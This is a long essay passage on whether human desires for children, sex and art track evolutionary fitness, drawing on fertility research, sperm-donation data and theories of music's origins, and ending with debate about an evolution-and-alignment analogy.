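The study is limited to one region of a country with a generous welfare state. Healthier people may have had both more children and more robust ones, which could hide a disadvantage of large families. The study also did not count help given to brothers and sisters. But such help would make up for a forgone child only if it satisfied Hamilton's rule, and few families in modern Sweden are likely to manage that. In rich countries, then, a couple who stop at two generally leave fewer descendants than they could.

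### Why families shrank

One explanation for small families is evolutionary mismatch. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of evolutionary theories, describes a version in which selection never equipped people to choose the best family size, because sex produced children whether or not people chose to have them, until modern contraception separated sex from reproduction. This explains how people can have so few children, but not why they began to want fewer before modern contraception existed.

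A second explanation is competition for status. Kaplan and colleagues argue that selection made people strive for wealth and standing, and weigh further births against them, because for most of the past wealth and standing led to surviving descendants. Foragers stored wealth mainly as body fat, which the body could turn into a pregnancy, but money doesn't automatically lead to more children. Jobs also came to reward schooling, and falling death rates made it safer to invest heavily in each child. Parents can always spend more on education, so they have fewer children. Some also start too late to have the number they wanted, because of their own years in education.

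*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that modern children no longer help produce the family's food, and that parents get less help with child care because their relatives live farther away.

The Swedish results fit this account well, since small families gained status but had fewer descendants. Recent figures are harder to reconcile with it. Kaplan and colleagues expected fertility below replacement mainly among the highly educated, because of long training and late marriage. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the latest decline in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, and they argue that none of the usual mechanisms can explain this.

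They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes of mind have large effects. Imagine ten women, of whom two have no children, two have one, four have two and two have three. They average 1.6 children, low enough for a population to shrink steeply. If four of them had decided differently, so that the two childless women had two children each and two of the mothers of two had a third, the average would be 2.2, enough to keep the population stable.

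A third explanation, cultural transmission, can account for the spread of small families to people who gain little from extra schooling. People learn what family size is normal from those around them. In a village, most of those people are relatives, who have a genetic interest in new babies and tend to encourage them. This encouragement weakens in a city with schools and mass media, where most of the people around them are unrelated. A small-family norm could then spread from the educated to everyone else. But imitation alone doesn't explain why anyone first adopted the small-family norm, or why it replaced the large-family norm rather than the other way around.

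These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The review sorts such theories by whether they address the origin, the spread or the persistence of low fertility, and the evidence fits a combination in which rising returns to education started the decline, imitation spread it and contraception made it easy to continue. All three involve mismatch in the broad sense, because desires for status, approval and sex now together lead people to have fewer descendants than they could.

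### Will selection bring large families back?

If people who want many children pass that inclination on, their descendants should make up a growing share of the population, and fertility should rise again. Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this idea into a population forecast in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). UN forecasters assume that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-term level. When Collins and Page modeled fertility as heritable instead, it tended to increase in those countries, and world population grew larger than the UN expects.

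The ten imaginary women have sixteen children, of whom two grew up as only children, eight in families of two and six in families of three. The average woman has 1.6 children, but the average child comes from a family of 2.25, a gap of 0.65, because large families contribute more children. If children inherit a fraction h² of that gap, where h² is the heritability of family size, average fertility rises by h² × 0.65 in each generation.

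With a heritability of 0.2, fertility rises by 0.13 children per generation and takes about four generations, or some 115 years, to go from 1.6 to 2.1. With a heritability of 0.1, it takes nearly eight generations, or 230 years. Both figures assume that nothing else changes.

Other influences have been changing fertility much faster. Between 1990 and 2024, roughly one generation, global fertility fell by about one child per woman, eight times the larger of these gains. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted trends for 236 countries and territories and found that 219 were negative and none were levelling off. Selection could be pushing fertility upward in all these places without anyone being able to detect it. According to the Pew Research Center, the UN expects a slight rise in Europe by 2100, but that follows from the UN's assumption about long-term levels and isn't evidence of selection.

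The Swedish lineages also suggest that the inheritance of family size can be weak. People from families with seven or more children had only a twentieth of a standard deviation more children than people from families with one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. Early deaths in the large families hid part of the effect, and these people were born while family sizes were falling, when upbringing may have had little influence. Inherited differences might matter more now that nearly every birth is a choice. Still, anyone who forecasts a fertility rebound within a century has to assume that children resemble their parents more closely than they did in this cohort.

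Culture can be inherited too. A religious community whose members have six children each will grow quickly if most of the children stay, but it will lose its advantage if they leave and adopt their neighbours' habits.

A rebound in fertility is therefore plausible over many generations, provided that the inclination to have large families is heritable and conditions stop pushing fertility down. The rebound would not necessarily make anyone care about fitness. Goodman and colleagues note that one of the most consistent findings in studies of current selection is an advantage for people who have their first child early. Selection might instead favour further proxies, such as impatience, religious feeling or a stronger fondness for babies.

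### Sex and family size by the four questions

People desire pleasure, closeness and a particular partner in sex. None of these includes conception, so what they desire is far from inclusive fitness. The wish for a family of a certain size comes closer because it is at least about children, but the size people prefer depends on money, work and what their friends do.

In ancestral conditions, sexual desire was a close but imperfect proxy for fitness. Without reliable contraception, sex led to pregnancy often enough, and other desires led people to keep the babies alive. It is less certain how well people's decisions about having more children served fitness, because much of the spacing between foragers' births was physiological, and studies have rarely found that an intermediate number of births maximizes fitness, as theory predicts.

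In rich countries, contraception and small families now both take people's behavior far from what would maximize their inclusive fitness. A couple can have sex for decades without a pregnancy, and Swedish data show that people who have fewer children do not make up the difference in later generations. Unlike eating too much sugar, these behaviors directly reduce reproduction.

People who use contraception know that it prevents pregnancy and use it for that reason, whereas someone who drinks diet cola may never have thought about why sweetness is pleasant. Many people who use contraception end up with fewer children than they hoped for and regret it, but they regret the son or daughter they didn't have rather than the genes they didn't pass on.

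## Wanting children, and declining to donate sperm

Wanting a child is closer to wanting fitness than wanting sugar or sex is. A child carries half of each parent's genes, and few childless people can make up for that by helping relatives. If people wanted fitness itself, we would be most likely to see it in their wish for children.

### How strongly people want children

Sexual desire leads to pregnancies and parental care keeps babies alive, so a separate desire for babies might not have been needed for reproduction. In *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, Brase and Brase (2012) studied "baby fever", a visceral longing to have a baby, and found it in both sexes. Women reported wanting a baby more often than wanting sex, while men reported the reverse. Gary Brase told Live Science that the longing becomes less frequent in women as they age and have children, but tends to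 become more frequent in men as they age. Selection apparently did produce a desire for babies themselves, but it weakens as a woman has more children, which would be odd if the desire were for as many descendants as possible.

Many people say they have always wanted children. In *Threat of biographical disruption*, a study of infertility after cancer, 60% of women and 54% of men agreed that they had wanted to be a parent for as long as they could remember. About seven in ten rated parenthood above a satisfying career. These figures may be too high for the general public, because people who may have lost the chance to have children probably value parenthood more than others do.

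Few of the reasons people give for wanting children have much to do with descendants. Wang and Feng (2026), in *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults*, sorted the motives of 10,671 people into emotional fulfilment, family responsibility and traditional usefulness. *Childbearing intention and its associated factors*, a review, reports that the women who most wanted children wanted to feel needed and connected, or looked forward to pregnancy and infancy. It also reports that in India women without sons are more likely to have another child than women without daughters. A daughter carries as many of her mother's genes as a son does, so parents who keep trying for a boy want something besides copies of their genes.

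### Does the child have to be genetically theirs?

Most people at a fertility clinic want a child who is genetically their own, which would not matter if they only wanted to raise and love a child. Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, sent questionnaires to both partners of 201 couples just after their first consultation at one of two Belgian clinics. Of the 195 people who replied, 98% preferred a child who was genetically their own. About 35% wanted only such a child, and another 31% did not think they would want any other. The remaining third would consider a child who was not genetically their own or did not mind either way.

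Patients go to great lengths to satisfy this preference. *'Genes versus children'* describes couples with poor prospects who go through repeated failed cycles of invasive treatment and may never consider donation or adoption, though these could be more likely to give them a child. A man interviewed for *Single fathers’ experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* said he used a separate egg donor so that the surrogate would be "growing my baby rather than giving me yours". The law sometimes recognises the preference too. According to *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood*, Singapore's Court of Appeal has allowed parents to sue for "loss of genetic affinity" when a clinic's mistake left them with a child who lacked the intended genetic tie.

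This is the best evidence that human desires come close to fitness, but the patients' reasons weaken it. Hendriks and colleagues asked how much each possible reason mattered and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. The wish "to experience a natural process", which included conceiving through intercourse and having a child who represented the couple's union, scored highest, at 6.1. The wish to pass on one's genes scored 3.5, roughly "slightly important", even though that category also included the wish to recognise oneself in the child.

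Both men and women also cared more about their partner's genetic link to the child than about their own. Half of the men insisted that their partner be the genetic mother, while 42% insisted on being the genetic father. A man passes on just as many genes to a child when the egg comes from a donor. Using his partner's egg might still benefit him indirectly if she took better care of a child related to her, but a simpler explanation is that couples want a child who belongs to them both.

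The preference may also weaken when a genetic child seems less likely. Nearly all of these patients still expected to have one, but the women who had reason to doubt it attached less importance to the genetic link. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys in which 35% of the Swedish public and 78% of the Canadian public considered the link important. A difference that large suggests that culture or the wording of the question strongly affects the answer.

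### How love attaches to children who are not kin

Until very recently no parent could inspect a child's genes, so selection could only make parents respond to signs that usually went along with kinship. A ewe, for example, learns her lamb's smell in the first hours after birth and then butts other lambs away. If her lamb dies, shepherds can get her to suckle an orphan by dressing it in the dead lamb's skin.

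Human cues are also indirect. A woman knows which baby she gave birth to, but a man has to rely on his relationship with the mother and perhaps on the child's looks. Siblings seem to recognise each other partly from growing up in the same home, and older ones partly from seeing their mother nurse the younger ones. Children raised together in the communal nurseries of Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other, although most were unrelated and nobody forbade it. Growing up together had apparently made them feel like siblings.

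Such cues worked because a baby whom a forager carried and fed every day was nearly always a relative. A more suspicious parent would have wasted less effort on other people's children, but might have rejected their own child by mistake and lost it altogether. A good deal of misplaced affection would therefore have persisted under selection.

Egg donation and adoption can provide the cues for parental love without genetic kinship. A woman who becomes pregnant with a donated egg carries the baby, gives birth and breastfeeds, but all the genes from the egg are another woman's. Adoptive parents don't go through the pregnancy, but they care for the child every day and commonly love the child as fiercely as any other parents. Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which donor conception did no lasting harm to family relationships. The cues don't even have to come from a human. A puppy has a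 round face and large eyes and depends on its owner, which is enough for many people to call themselves its parents.

Kinship still influences parental love. In many small societies, adoptive parents are usually the child's aunts, uncles or grandparents, whose help may well satisfy Hamilton's rule. Stepparents tend to spend less on stepchildren than on their own children, and part of what they do spend may help them keep a partner with whom they can have more children. A devoted stepfather is therefore weaker evidence that parental love can stray from inclusive fitness than a couple who adopt a stranger's baby from another continent.

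But relatedness does not determine when this love begins. In a discussion of Soares's claim that humans are not fitness maximizers, one participant said her first pregnancy made her feel part of an organism that spans generations, and took this as a sign that she was pursuing fitness. Another replied that someone who pursued fitness would already have felt the same about her cousins and their children, only less strongly. Pregnancy triggered this feeling in her, as one would expect if the love depends on cues.

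### The cheapest way to have many children

Small families are an imperfect test of whether people want fitness, because raising a child takes years of work and a lot of money. Sperm donation requires almost none of either. Other people raise the child, and in Britain the clinic pays the donor £45 a visit, according to the BBC's *Sperm donor cash rises by £10 as UK faces shortage*. Men who donate through a licensed British clinic have no legal responsibility for the children.

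Donating sperm can give a man many children. The HFEA, the British fertility regulator, expects clinics to create no more than ten families from one donor, but a family can use the same donor more than once. Diena.lt's *Šokiruojantys skaičiai* reports from the regulator's data that 1,569 donors have at least 12 children each and at least 23,036 in total. The average is about 15 per donor, more than seven times as many as a father of two has. Four donors have 41 or more.

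Very few men donate sperm. About 400 new donors a year registered in Britain in the early 1990s and about 800 in the late 2010s, including donors whose sperm came from abroad, according to HFEA's *Trends in egg sperm and embryo donation 2020*. Britain has roughly ten million men of suitable age, so fewer than one in ten thousand registers each year. Switzerland had 935 registered donors in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *When sperm crosses borders, national safeguards fall short*. Britain set up a National Sperm Bank with government money in 2014 to relieve the shortage, but it recruited only eight donors and closed in less than two years (Graham, Freeman and Jadva, 2019, *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating*).

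Critics of the idea that humans maximize fitness argue that if men wanted above all to spread their genes and knew how sperm banks worked, many would try to donate. Because demand for donor sperm is limited, they would have to compete for places, and banks could charge them. Instead, banks pay donors, and British clinics still import sperm to meet demand. The payments are better evidence than the number of donors, because a low number could also mean that the places were full.

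### Why the queue is short

Many men apply to donate sperm but few become donors, mainly because most applicants withdraw. Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank that also operates in the United States, accepted 3.79% of 11,712 applicants (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026, *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors*). Of all applicants, 55% withdrew, and the bank turned down about 40% because of their health, lifestyle or sperm quality (University of Sheffield, *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors*).

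If the men who withdrew would have passed as often as those who stayed, a man who completed the process would have had about an 8% chance of being accepted. If an accepted donor has ten children, that is an average of 0.8 children for each man who completes the process, in return for some forms, tests and clinic visits. The estimate is rough, since customers may pass over some donors and many men have no doubt ruled themselves out before applying. But a man who cared mainly about fitness would still find the opportunity hard to turn down.

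Donation also has drawbacks for the donor. He has to give samples regularly and abstain from ejaculation beforehand, which can be awkward if he has a partner or is looking for one. A wife may dislike the idea. British donors must also accept that the children can contact them after turning 18, and the law may treat men who donate privately as the father and require them to pay for the child's upbringing. The men who go ahead don't seem greatly troubled. Graham and colleagues surveyed 168 sperm-bank donors and found that 80% had no concerns, though donors are a self-selected group and other men may have good reason to refuse. Still, these drawbacks mostly affect a man's comfort, money and marriage. Donating would have to prevent him from having fifteen other children to offset fifteen conceived with his sperm.

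Others reply that the opportunity is too new. No forager could father a child by donating sperm, so men could not have evolved a desire to do it. The desire for children that they did inherit is largely a desire to raise them, which donation does not satisfy. This is probably the right explanation, but it supports the critics' case that men are adaptation-executors.

Even donors tend to have stronger motives than passing on their genes. Graham and colleagues asked the sperm-bank donors and 70 men who had fathered children through a website connecting donors with recipients to rate their motives from 1 to 5. In both groups, the median rating was 4 for passing on their genes and 5 for helping others. Donors seem to care much more about passing on their genes than the Belgian patients did, though the questionnaires differed. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* lists money, curiosity about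 sperm quality and altruism as the main motives found in earlier research.

### Are there any human fitness maximizers?

Some people come closer to pursuing inclusive fitness. The participant who described her first pregnancy also said she knew people who made every major decision with the number and quality of their children in mind, and she expected selection to make such people the majority. Others replied that these parents wanted children to bring up, and that they did not donate eggs, urge their brothers to donate sperm, or wonder whether making their children poorer would lead to more grandchildren. She eventually withdrew the claim, explaining that she had used "optimizer" in a looser sense than Soares.

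A better candidate is a man whom a British family court named to protect women. He claims to have fathered more than 180 children as an unregulated donor, according to a BBC report relayed by the clinic Complete Fertility (2025). The judge described him as a man who "sets about increasing the number of his children around the globe". Swissinfo mentions a Dutch donor with hundreds of children in many countries, the subject of the Netflix series *The Man with 1,000 Kids*. Several fertility doctors have also secretly used their own sperm on patients and fathered dozens of children.

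A large number of children does not prove that anyone intended it. One Danish donor gave sperm to a commercial bank, which sold it to clinics in 14 countries, and at least 197 children in Europe were conceived with it. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reports that 53 of them were born in Belgium, where the law allows six women per donor, and that inspectors there have found 121 breaches of that limit. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the donor wanted so many children. He unknowingly passed on a mutation that greatly raises the risk of cancer, and some of the children have died. B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026) reports that European specialists now want a shared register and a common limit, partly in response to cases like this.

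The fertility doctors clearly did act on purpose, but even they passed up easy ways to have more children. One participant in the discussion observed that none of them is known to have spent his savings on surrogate mothers or bribed colleagues to use his sperm, though a wealthy doctor could have paid for a dozen surrogate births. Another suggested a stricter test: telling a man who wants as many children as possible that he would have more if he gave up sex and saved all his sperm for donation. A maximizer of modest intelligence would stop having sex at once. A man who refuses wants some mixture of children, pleasure and perhaps the pride of having fathered so many.

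A few people may want something very close to inclusive fitness, and we cannot rule out that someone wants exactly that. Such a person would matter little to the argument from evolution, which depends only on the claim that selection did not reliably produce such people.

### Children without genomes

In a thought experiment that separates children from their genes, Soares asks parents whether they really care that their children have genomes, and whether they would protest that almost everything of value had been lost if the children moved to silicon. In such a case, a computer takes over running a daughter's mind. She keeps her memories and sense of humour and still phones her parents, but her body and its DNA are gone.

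In terms of inclusive fitness, this is about as bad as her death. She will pass on no genes, so she adds nothing more to her parents' fitness unless she helps her relatives have more children. Someone who valued her for the sake of fitness should therefore grieve almost as if she had died. Soares expects that most parents would still love her. If they would, this case supports the same conclusion as the DNA-replacing treatment in his book with Yudkowsky, that parents love the child and not the genome.

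Not everybody gives the answer he expects. One father in the discussion said that he obviously did care about the genome and did not recognise "genomeless people" as a category. But a parent can object to the move out of fear for his daughter. He may doubt that the machine is conscious, or believe that it holds a copy while she is dead. To learn whether he values the genes, we have to ask whether he would still think something terrible had happened if he were convinced that she had survived and was happy. Even then, he might regret the grandchildren he will not have rather than the loss of the DNA.

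A subtler objection is that fitness may not require DNA. Selection acted on genes made of DNA, but throughout human history DNA was the only way for the relevant information to pass from parent to child. "Copy your DNA" and "copy your inherited pattern in any material" therefore fit the record equally well, and a digital daughter who has digital children may be a success by the second standard. Biologists do mean genes when they speak of inclusive fitness, but we can avoid the dispute over words by supposing that the daughter's mind survives and nothing inherited from her parents is ever copied again. I don't know of any survey of parents on this question, but it seems unlikely that many would stop loving her.

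Hypothetical questions this strange are weak evidence of what people would do, but a more familiar case supports the same conclusion. Parents agree to cancer treatments that will leave a child sterile in order to save the child's life. They may mourn the loss of grandchildren, but they do not love the child less or move her share of the family's money to a fertile brother. If their goal were fitness, they would at least be tempted to move the money.

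The thought experiment cannot show that genes play no part in what parents want, because Soares asks about a child the parents already love. The Belgian patients preferred a genetically related child before they had one. The two findings are consistent if genetic parenthood influences which child people set out to have, and people then come to love that particular child.

### The wish for children by the four questions

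People want a child to love and bring up, preferably the biological child of both partners. This desire is much closer to fitness than the desire for sweetness or sexual pleasure, since for most people the preferred child carries their genes. It still differs from fitness because people want only a few children, they want to be there while those children grow up, and an unrelated child can satisfy the wish.

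By the second question, the desire for children came close to matching inclusive fitness in ancestral conditions, because babies needed years of care and the babies a parent had the chance to love were mostly kin.

The desire for children still raises fitness, since people who want children usually have more of them than people who don't. But it falls far short of producing as many descendants as is now possible, because a healthy man could have several times as many by donating sperm at a clinic as he is likely to raise at home.

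For nearly everyone, wanting children is very different from wanting to maximize inclusive fitness. Men who hear that donating sperm would multiply their descendants seldom feel that they have been missing out, and most of those who do go to a clinic to donate say their main reason is to help someone else become a parent.

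## Art and music

A child carries its parents' genes and sugar supplies energy, but it is hard to see how a song helps anyone reproduce. This puzzled Darwin too, who remarked that neither enjoying music nor being able to make it is of the least use in daily life (quoted in Savage, Loui and colleagues, 2020, *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*). Art and music have therefore become the usual examples of human desires with no connection to fitness.

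Music's apparent uselessness is weak evidence that the love of it wasn't closely tied to fitness in ancestral conditions, since a person who knew nothing about nutrition would see no use in liking sweetness either. Whether the love of music was closely tied to fitness depends on why people have it, and researchers disagree about that.

Savage and colleagues distinguish music, meaning the songs, instruments and dances of a particular culture, from musicality, the biological capacity to perceive, make and enjoy them. Researchers disagree about whether musicality helped our ancestors to reproduce or was a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. None of them thinks selection produced a taste for a specific form of music, such as the string quartet.

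### Four explanations of music

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested in 1997 that music is "auditory cheesecake", which pleases several mental faculties at once. On this view, a melody appeals to abilities that evolved for following speech, hearing emotion in a voice and picking out separate sounds in a noisy place. Music would then be a by-product, and its appeal would resemble that of a supernormal stimulus such as the oystercatcher's giant egg. Nothing in the brain would have evolved specifically for music, and every ingredient of music should also appear in some other ability.

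Darwin guessed that music began as courtship, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller revived the idea in 2000. *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited* describes musicality, on this account, as a reliable signal of fine motor skills and advanced cognitive abilities that is hard to produce. A good performance would reveal qualities that a potential mate cannot see directly. The account predicts that musical people have more success with mates and that musical ability or interest develops around puberty. In its simplest form, it also predicts that men are more eager to perform and women are more discerning listeners, because having a child requires at least a pregnancy from a woman, which gives her more reason to be choosy.

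Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, ask why an animal should believe what it hears from others whose interests conflict with its own. It can do so safely when the sound is hard to fake. For example, five distinct howls at once mean at least five wolves. The paper proposes that music evolved to provide reliable information in two situations. A group that drums and dances in close coordination shows outsiders its size and how well its members cooperate. A parent who sings to a baby shows it that someone is nearby and paying attention. The account predicts that group performances and lullabies are widespread, and that listeners can recognise them even in an unfamiliar culture.

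Savage and colleagues think that music evolved because it strengthens bonds between people. Other primates bond by grooming, which occupies two animals at a time and takes too long in groups of more than about twenty. A steady beat and a repeated tune let many people anticipate one another and move together, which they find rewarding and which makes them friendlier toward each other. Savage and colleagues think music started as a cultural invention and genetic changes followed, much as the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread after people began dairy farming. They predict that people sing together more often than alone, and that music bonds large groups better than conversation does.

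### What songs have in common

Samuel Mehr, first author on the signalling paper, also led a 2019 study of song around the world. His team found music in all 315 societies they checked. They analysed 4,709 descriptions of singing in 60 societies, along with 118 recordings from 86 societies, each of a lullaby, a dance song, a healing song or a love song. Singing varied more within societies than between them. Online listeners heard excerpts and chose which of the four purposes each song served. They were right about 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and found love songs especially hard to identify.

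*Musicality in human vocal communication* points out that if music is universal, a purely cultural origin is hard to defend. But universality cannot settle the dispute between Pinker and his critics, because a by-product of universal faculties would be universal too. Mehr and colleagues themselves give the example of the heart's beating sound, which every human has but which serves no function.

Mehr and colleagues offer five further reasons to doubt the by-product view. Song-like displays evolved independently in birds, whales, primates and insects. Music has a complex structure, in some ways like grammar. Newborns respond to rhythm and melody, some brain tissue appears to specialise in music, and the oldest known flutes date back at least 40,000 years. Several of these reasons are weaker than they look. Brain specialisation, for example, can come from learning. People who learn to read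 develop a brain area that specialises in written words, although writing is far too recent for selection to have produced it. Mehr and colleagues acknowledge that none of these findings is enough on its own to reject the by-product view. In a university press release by Sara Zaske, their co-author Edward Hagen says he does not think they can completely dismiss the cheesecake hypothesis, though he finds it a poor explanation of the evidence as a whole.

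People mostly sing together, as Savage and colleagues expected. *Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context* found that group performances made up 67% of 5,776 recorded songs and 65% of 2,581 written descriptions, the latter from Mehr's song study. But Mehr's account also predicts a lot of group singing, since a group needs to perform together to advertise its strength. Lullabies do not separate the two accounts either, because Savage and colleagues count the bond between parent and infant among those that music strengthens. The neuroscientist Fritz (2021), in *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding)*, complains that Savage and colleagues' hypothesis is so broad that it will be hard to test.

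Experiments on the body's response to music seem to offer more specific evidence. After people dance in synchrony they can bear more pain, which researchers take as a sign that the brain has released endorphins, its own opioids. The effect disappears when the dancers take naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. Mehr and colleagues reply that such an effect doesn't show that music evolved to produce it. Stroking a pet calms people, but nobody thinks stroking pets evolved for that purpose. They also argue that selection should favour free-riders, whose brains respond less to the endorphins and who could therefore benefit from everyone else's generosity after the dance without becoming more generous themselves. This objection is strong if the benefits of bonding go to the group as a whole, but weaker if they go to particular allies, as Savage and colleagues suggest, because people who never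 bond with anyone may get no help from others.

A better test might come from people with musical anhedonia, who get no pleasure from music. Savage and colleagues predict that these people have weaker social bonds than other people. If music is a by-product, there is no particular reason to expect this.

Neither the signalling account nor the bonding account fits every society. The Northern Ache of Paraguay have lost both dancing and singing to infants, although they had babies to soothe and companions to cooperate with. This does not refute either account, because an evolved capacity can go unused, but it suggests that lullabies and dances depend heavily on people learning them from others.

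### Do musical people have more mates?

Miller's account has been the easiest to check because it makes the most definite predictions. In 2015 the psychologist Miriam Mosing and her colleagues tested it on 10,975 Swedish twins aged 27 to 54. They measured the twins' musical achievements and how well they could tell pitches, melodies and rhythms apart, and compared the results with their number of sexual partners, age at first intercourse, attitudes to casual sex and number of children.

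Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a trait in which identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins is probably partly heritable. Among the twins studied, musical aptitude was moderately heritable, as the courtship account requires, but the more musical twins had no clear advantage with mates. Most of the associations between aptitude and mating success were too weak to be statistically significant, and some were the opposite of what the account predicts.

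Later papers describe this outcome differently. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* reports a negative association between musical ability and mating success, while *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction in others* reports no significant relation. Mehr and colleagues call the relations inconsistent and note that the few positive ones were weak and no stronger in men than in women. None of these descriptions supports Miller. However, Mosing and her colleagues had to rely on measures that were not designed for this purpose, and in a country with reliable contraception, the number of children is weak evidence of how attractive a person is. The second problem applies less to the number of partners.

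Other evidence counts against courtship as the main explanation. Children enjoy music long before puberty, and people everywhere sing while they work, mourn or greet visitors. Musical anhedonia and tone-deafness are as common in men as in women. In animals whose songs evolved through female choice, such as some songbirds, males are usually much better than females at learning songs, but humans show no such difference.

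A defender of Miller can reply that men and women both raise children and choose partners carefully, so both might need to impress potential partners. *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited* reports that musicality increases sexual attraction in both sexes. But a skill can be attractive without having evolved to attract. Many people find a good surgeon attractive, for example, although surgery is too recent to have evolved for that purpose.

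Courtship therefore seems to have played a minor role in the evolution of musicality, and the evidence doesn't establish which of the other three accounts are correct. In *Progress without exclusion in the search for an evolutionary basis of music*, Bowling, Hoeschele and Dunn (2021) consider credible signalling a strong contender but think Mehr and colleagues were wrong to exclude its rivals. More than one account may be right, because musicality has several components, which probably evolved at different times and for different reasons.

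The origin of visual art is at least as uncertain. People may enjoy looking at certain faces and landscapes because such preferences once led their ancestors to healthy mates and good places to live. Painting could then be a by-product of those preferences.

### Would you give up the enjoyment of beauty?

Soares proposes a way to find out what people want from beauty without knowing where the desire came from. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022, posted as So8res), he imagines someone who considers your love of visual beauty an inefficient way to pursue fitness. This person offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does whatever the enjoyment evolved to do, such as making you settle where it is safe and food is plentiful. The module would do this by calculation, and would account for consequences further in the future than your evolved tastes do.

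In Soares's thought experiment, the person who offers an operation to remove your enjoyment of art will also make you more desirable to potential mates, by exactly enough to offset any attractiveness you lose by not enjoying it. Someone who wanted only fitness would then have every reason to accept. Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers to refuse as well. He asks them to notice whether they are really counting future descendants when they look for reasons to say no, or defending something they love.

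Refusal alone proves less than it seems to, because a person might distrust the surgeon or suspect that the module will fail in some unforeseen way. Soares adds that if a small change to human psychology greatly increased fitness, selection would probably have produced it already. A fitness maximizer might therefore doubt that the offer is genuine. The reader has to accept that the module works and then see whether any reluctance remains.

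One commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* objects more generally that you can't find out what a mind is optimizing for by asking what it would do in a hypothetical situation. In our culture, a person who announces that they would trade all beauty for more descendants will probably put off friends and partners, and so have fewer descendants. A fitness maximizer would therefore say it wouldn't make the trade, just like everyone else.

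Another commenter agrees but says we can still ask ourselves the question privately, where nobody else will judge the answer. The first commenter replies that people are poor liars, so a mind that pursued fitness might do best to deceive itself as well, and would then answer "no" even privately. The first commenter adds that the title of Soares's post is a claim about humans in general, which private answers can't support unless people share them.

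The objection is correct that words alone cannot settle the matter, but self-deception would explain only what people say and think, not what they do. People whose minds secretly pursued fitness would still find excuses to do things that greatly increase it, and sperm banks would not have to pay donors. Readers who ask themselves the private question can still learn that they value beauty for itself, though they cannot prove that everyone else does.

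### An old drive with new consequences

Kaj Sotala counts the desire to make art among the many desires that selection gave people, so someone who neglects their family to paint is still acting on a desire their distant ancestors had. He thinks the claim that modern behaviour is completely different from what selection produced depends on the drive to make art being recent, which it is not.

Leogao replies, as in the case of falling birth rates, that the argument never required new drives. If people once painted on cave walls partly to tell others where to find food, the same drive might now lead someone to turn down a well-paid job and become an artist. The activity is also roughly the same, but it no longer has the effect that led selection to favour it.

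Leogao adds that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. The drive to breathe specifies it almost completely, but people moved by curiosity or compassion have to work out what to do, so their behaviour can change abruptly when their knowledge does. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people wiped out smallpox within a few decades. Fear of death, curiosity and concern for others were enough to motivate this, without any new desire.

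Sotala accepts that the behaviour was new but doubts that it broke with ancestral values. People in the distant past also hated disease, and they would probably cheer for the doctors if they heard about the campaign against smallpox.

The smallpox example also shows that new behaviour need not reduce fitness, because the campaign saved many children who later had children of their own. Each old drive has to be checked separately to see how far it now leads people away from fitness.

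How far the desire for music has strayed from what produced it depends partly on which account of its origin is correct. If Savage and colleagues are right, singing was rewarding because it bound people together. Recordings now give much of that reward to someone listening alone, without the bonding, much as sucralose gives sweetness without the calories. If Pinker is right, the pleasure of music never had an evolutionary function for recordings to separate it from.

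### Art and music by the four questions

People want music for its sound, the feeling it gives them and often the company of others singing or dancing. Painters and their admirers want beauty, skill or a good story. None of these desires is about having descendants, so their content is about as far from fitness as that of any human desire.

How well the desire for music served fitness in ancestral conditions is an open question. If music won allies or soothed babies in ways that helped them survive, the desire was a close proxy for fitness. The desire may instead be a by-product of useful faculties such as hearing and speech. In that case it was far from fitness and not a proxy at all, because selection never favoured it for its correlation with fitness.

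Today the love of art probably makes little difference to most people's fitness. It takes time and money that could go to children, and a few people give up family life for it, but it does not prevent pregnancy as the pill does. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who defended the idea of human fitness maximizers in the comments on Soares's post, asks how much fitness people lose by keeping their sense of beauty. Among the Swedish twins, musical ability had no strong relation to the number of children, which suggests that the loss is small. The love of art, the standard example of a useless desire, thus reduces fitness far less than the wish for a small family does.

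Learning about these theories does not seem to change what anyone wants. A listener who agrees with Pinker has no more reason to stop enjoying music than one who agrees with Savage and colleagues.

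## Whether eight billion people count as success

The cases so far compare what individuals want with what would spread their genes. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks this is the wrong comparison. He treats natural selection as a search for designs that replicate well, and measures its success by population. More than eight billion people are alive, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species by this measure. He argues that if human intelligence had stopped serving replication, the population would have suffered, but it has grown.

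### Counting people

For Cannell, a failure would have been a species that became clever enough for technology, came to prefer other activities to reproducing, and died out. If this happened often, archaeologists should have found the ruins of cities built by elephants, or by dinosaurs that vanished soon after they learned to build, but nobody has found any.

The missing ruins are weak evidence because they have other explanations. A commenter on the essay suggests that human-like intelligence may be so rare that hardly any species ever faced the danger, or that the first species to reach it leaves biology behind, so there is never a second case to find. Cannell acknowledges that we could not be asking the question if our ancestors had failed. We know of one species that got through and none that failed, so we can infer little about how often species get through.

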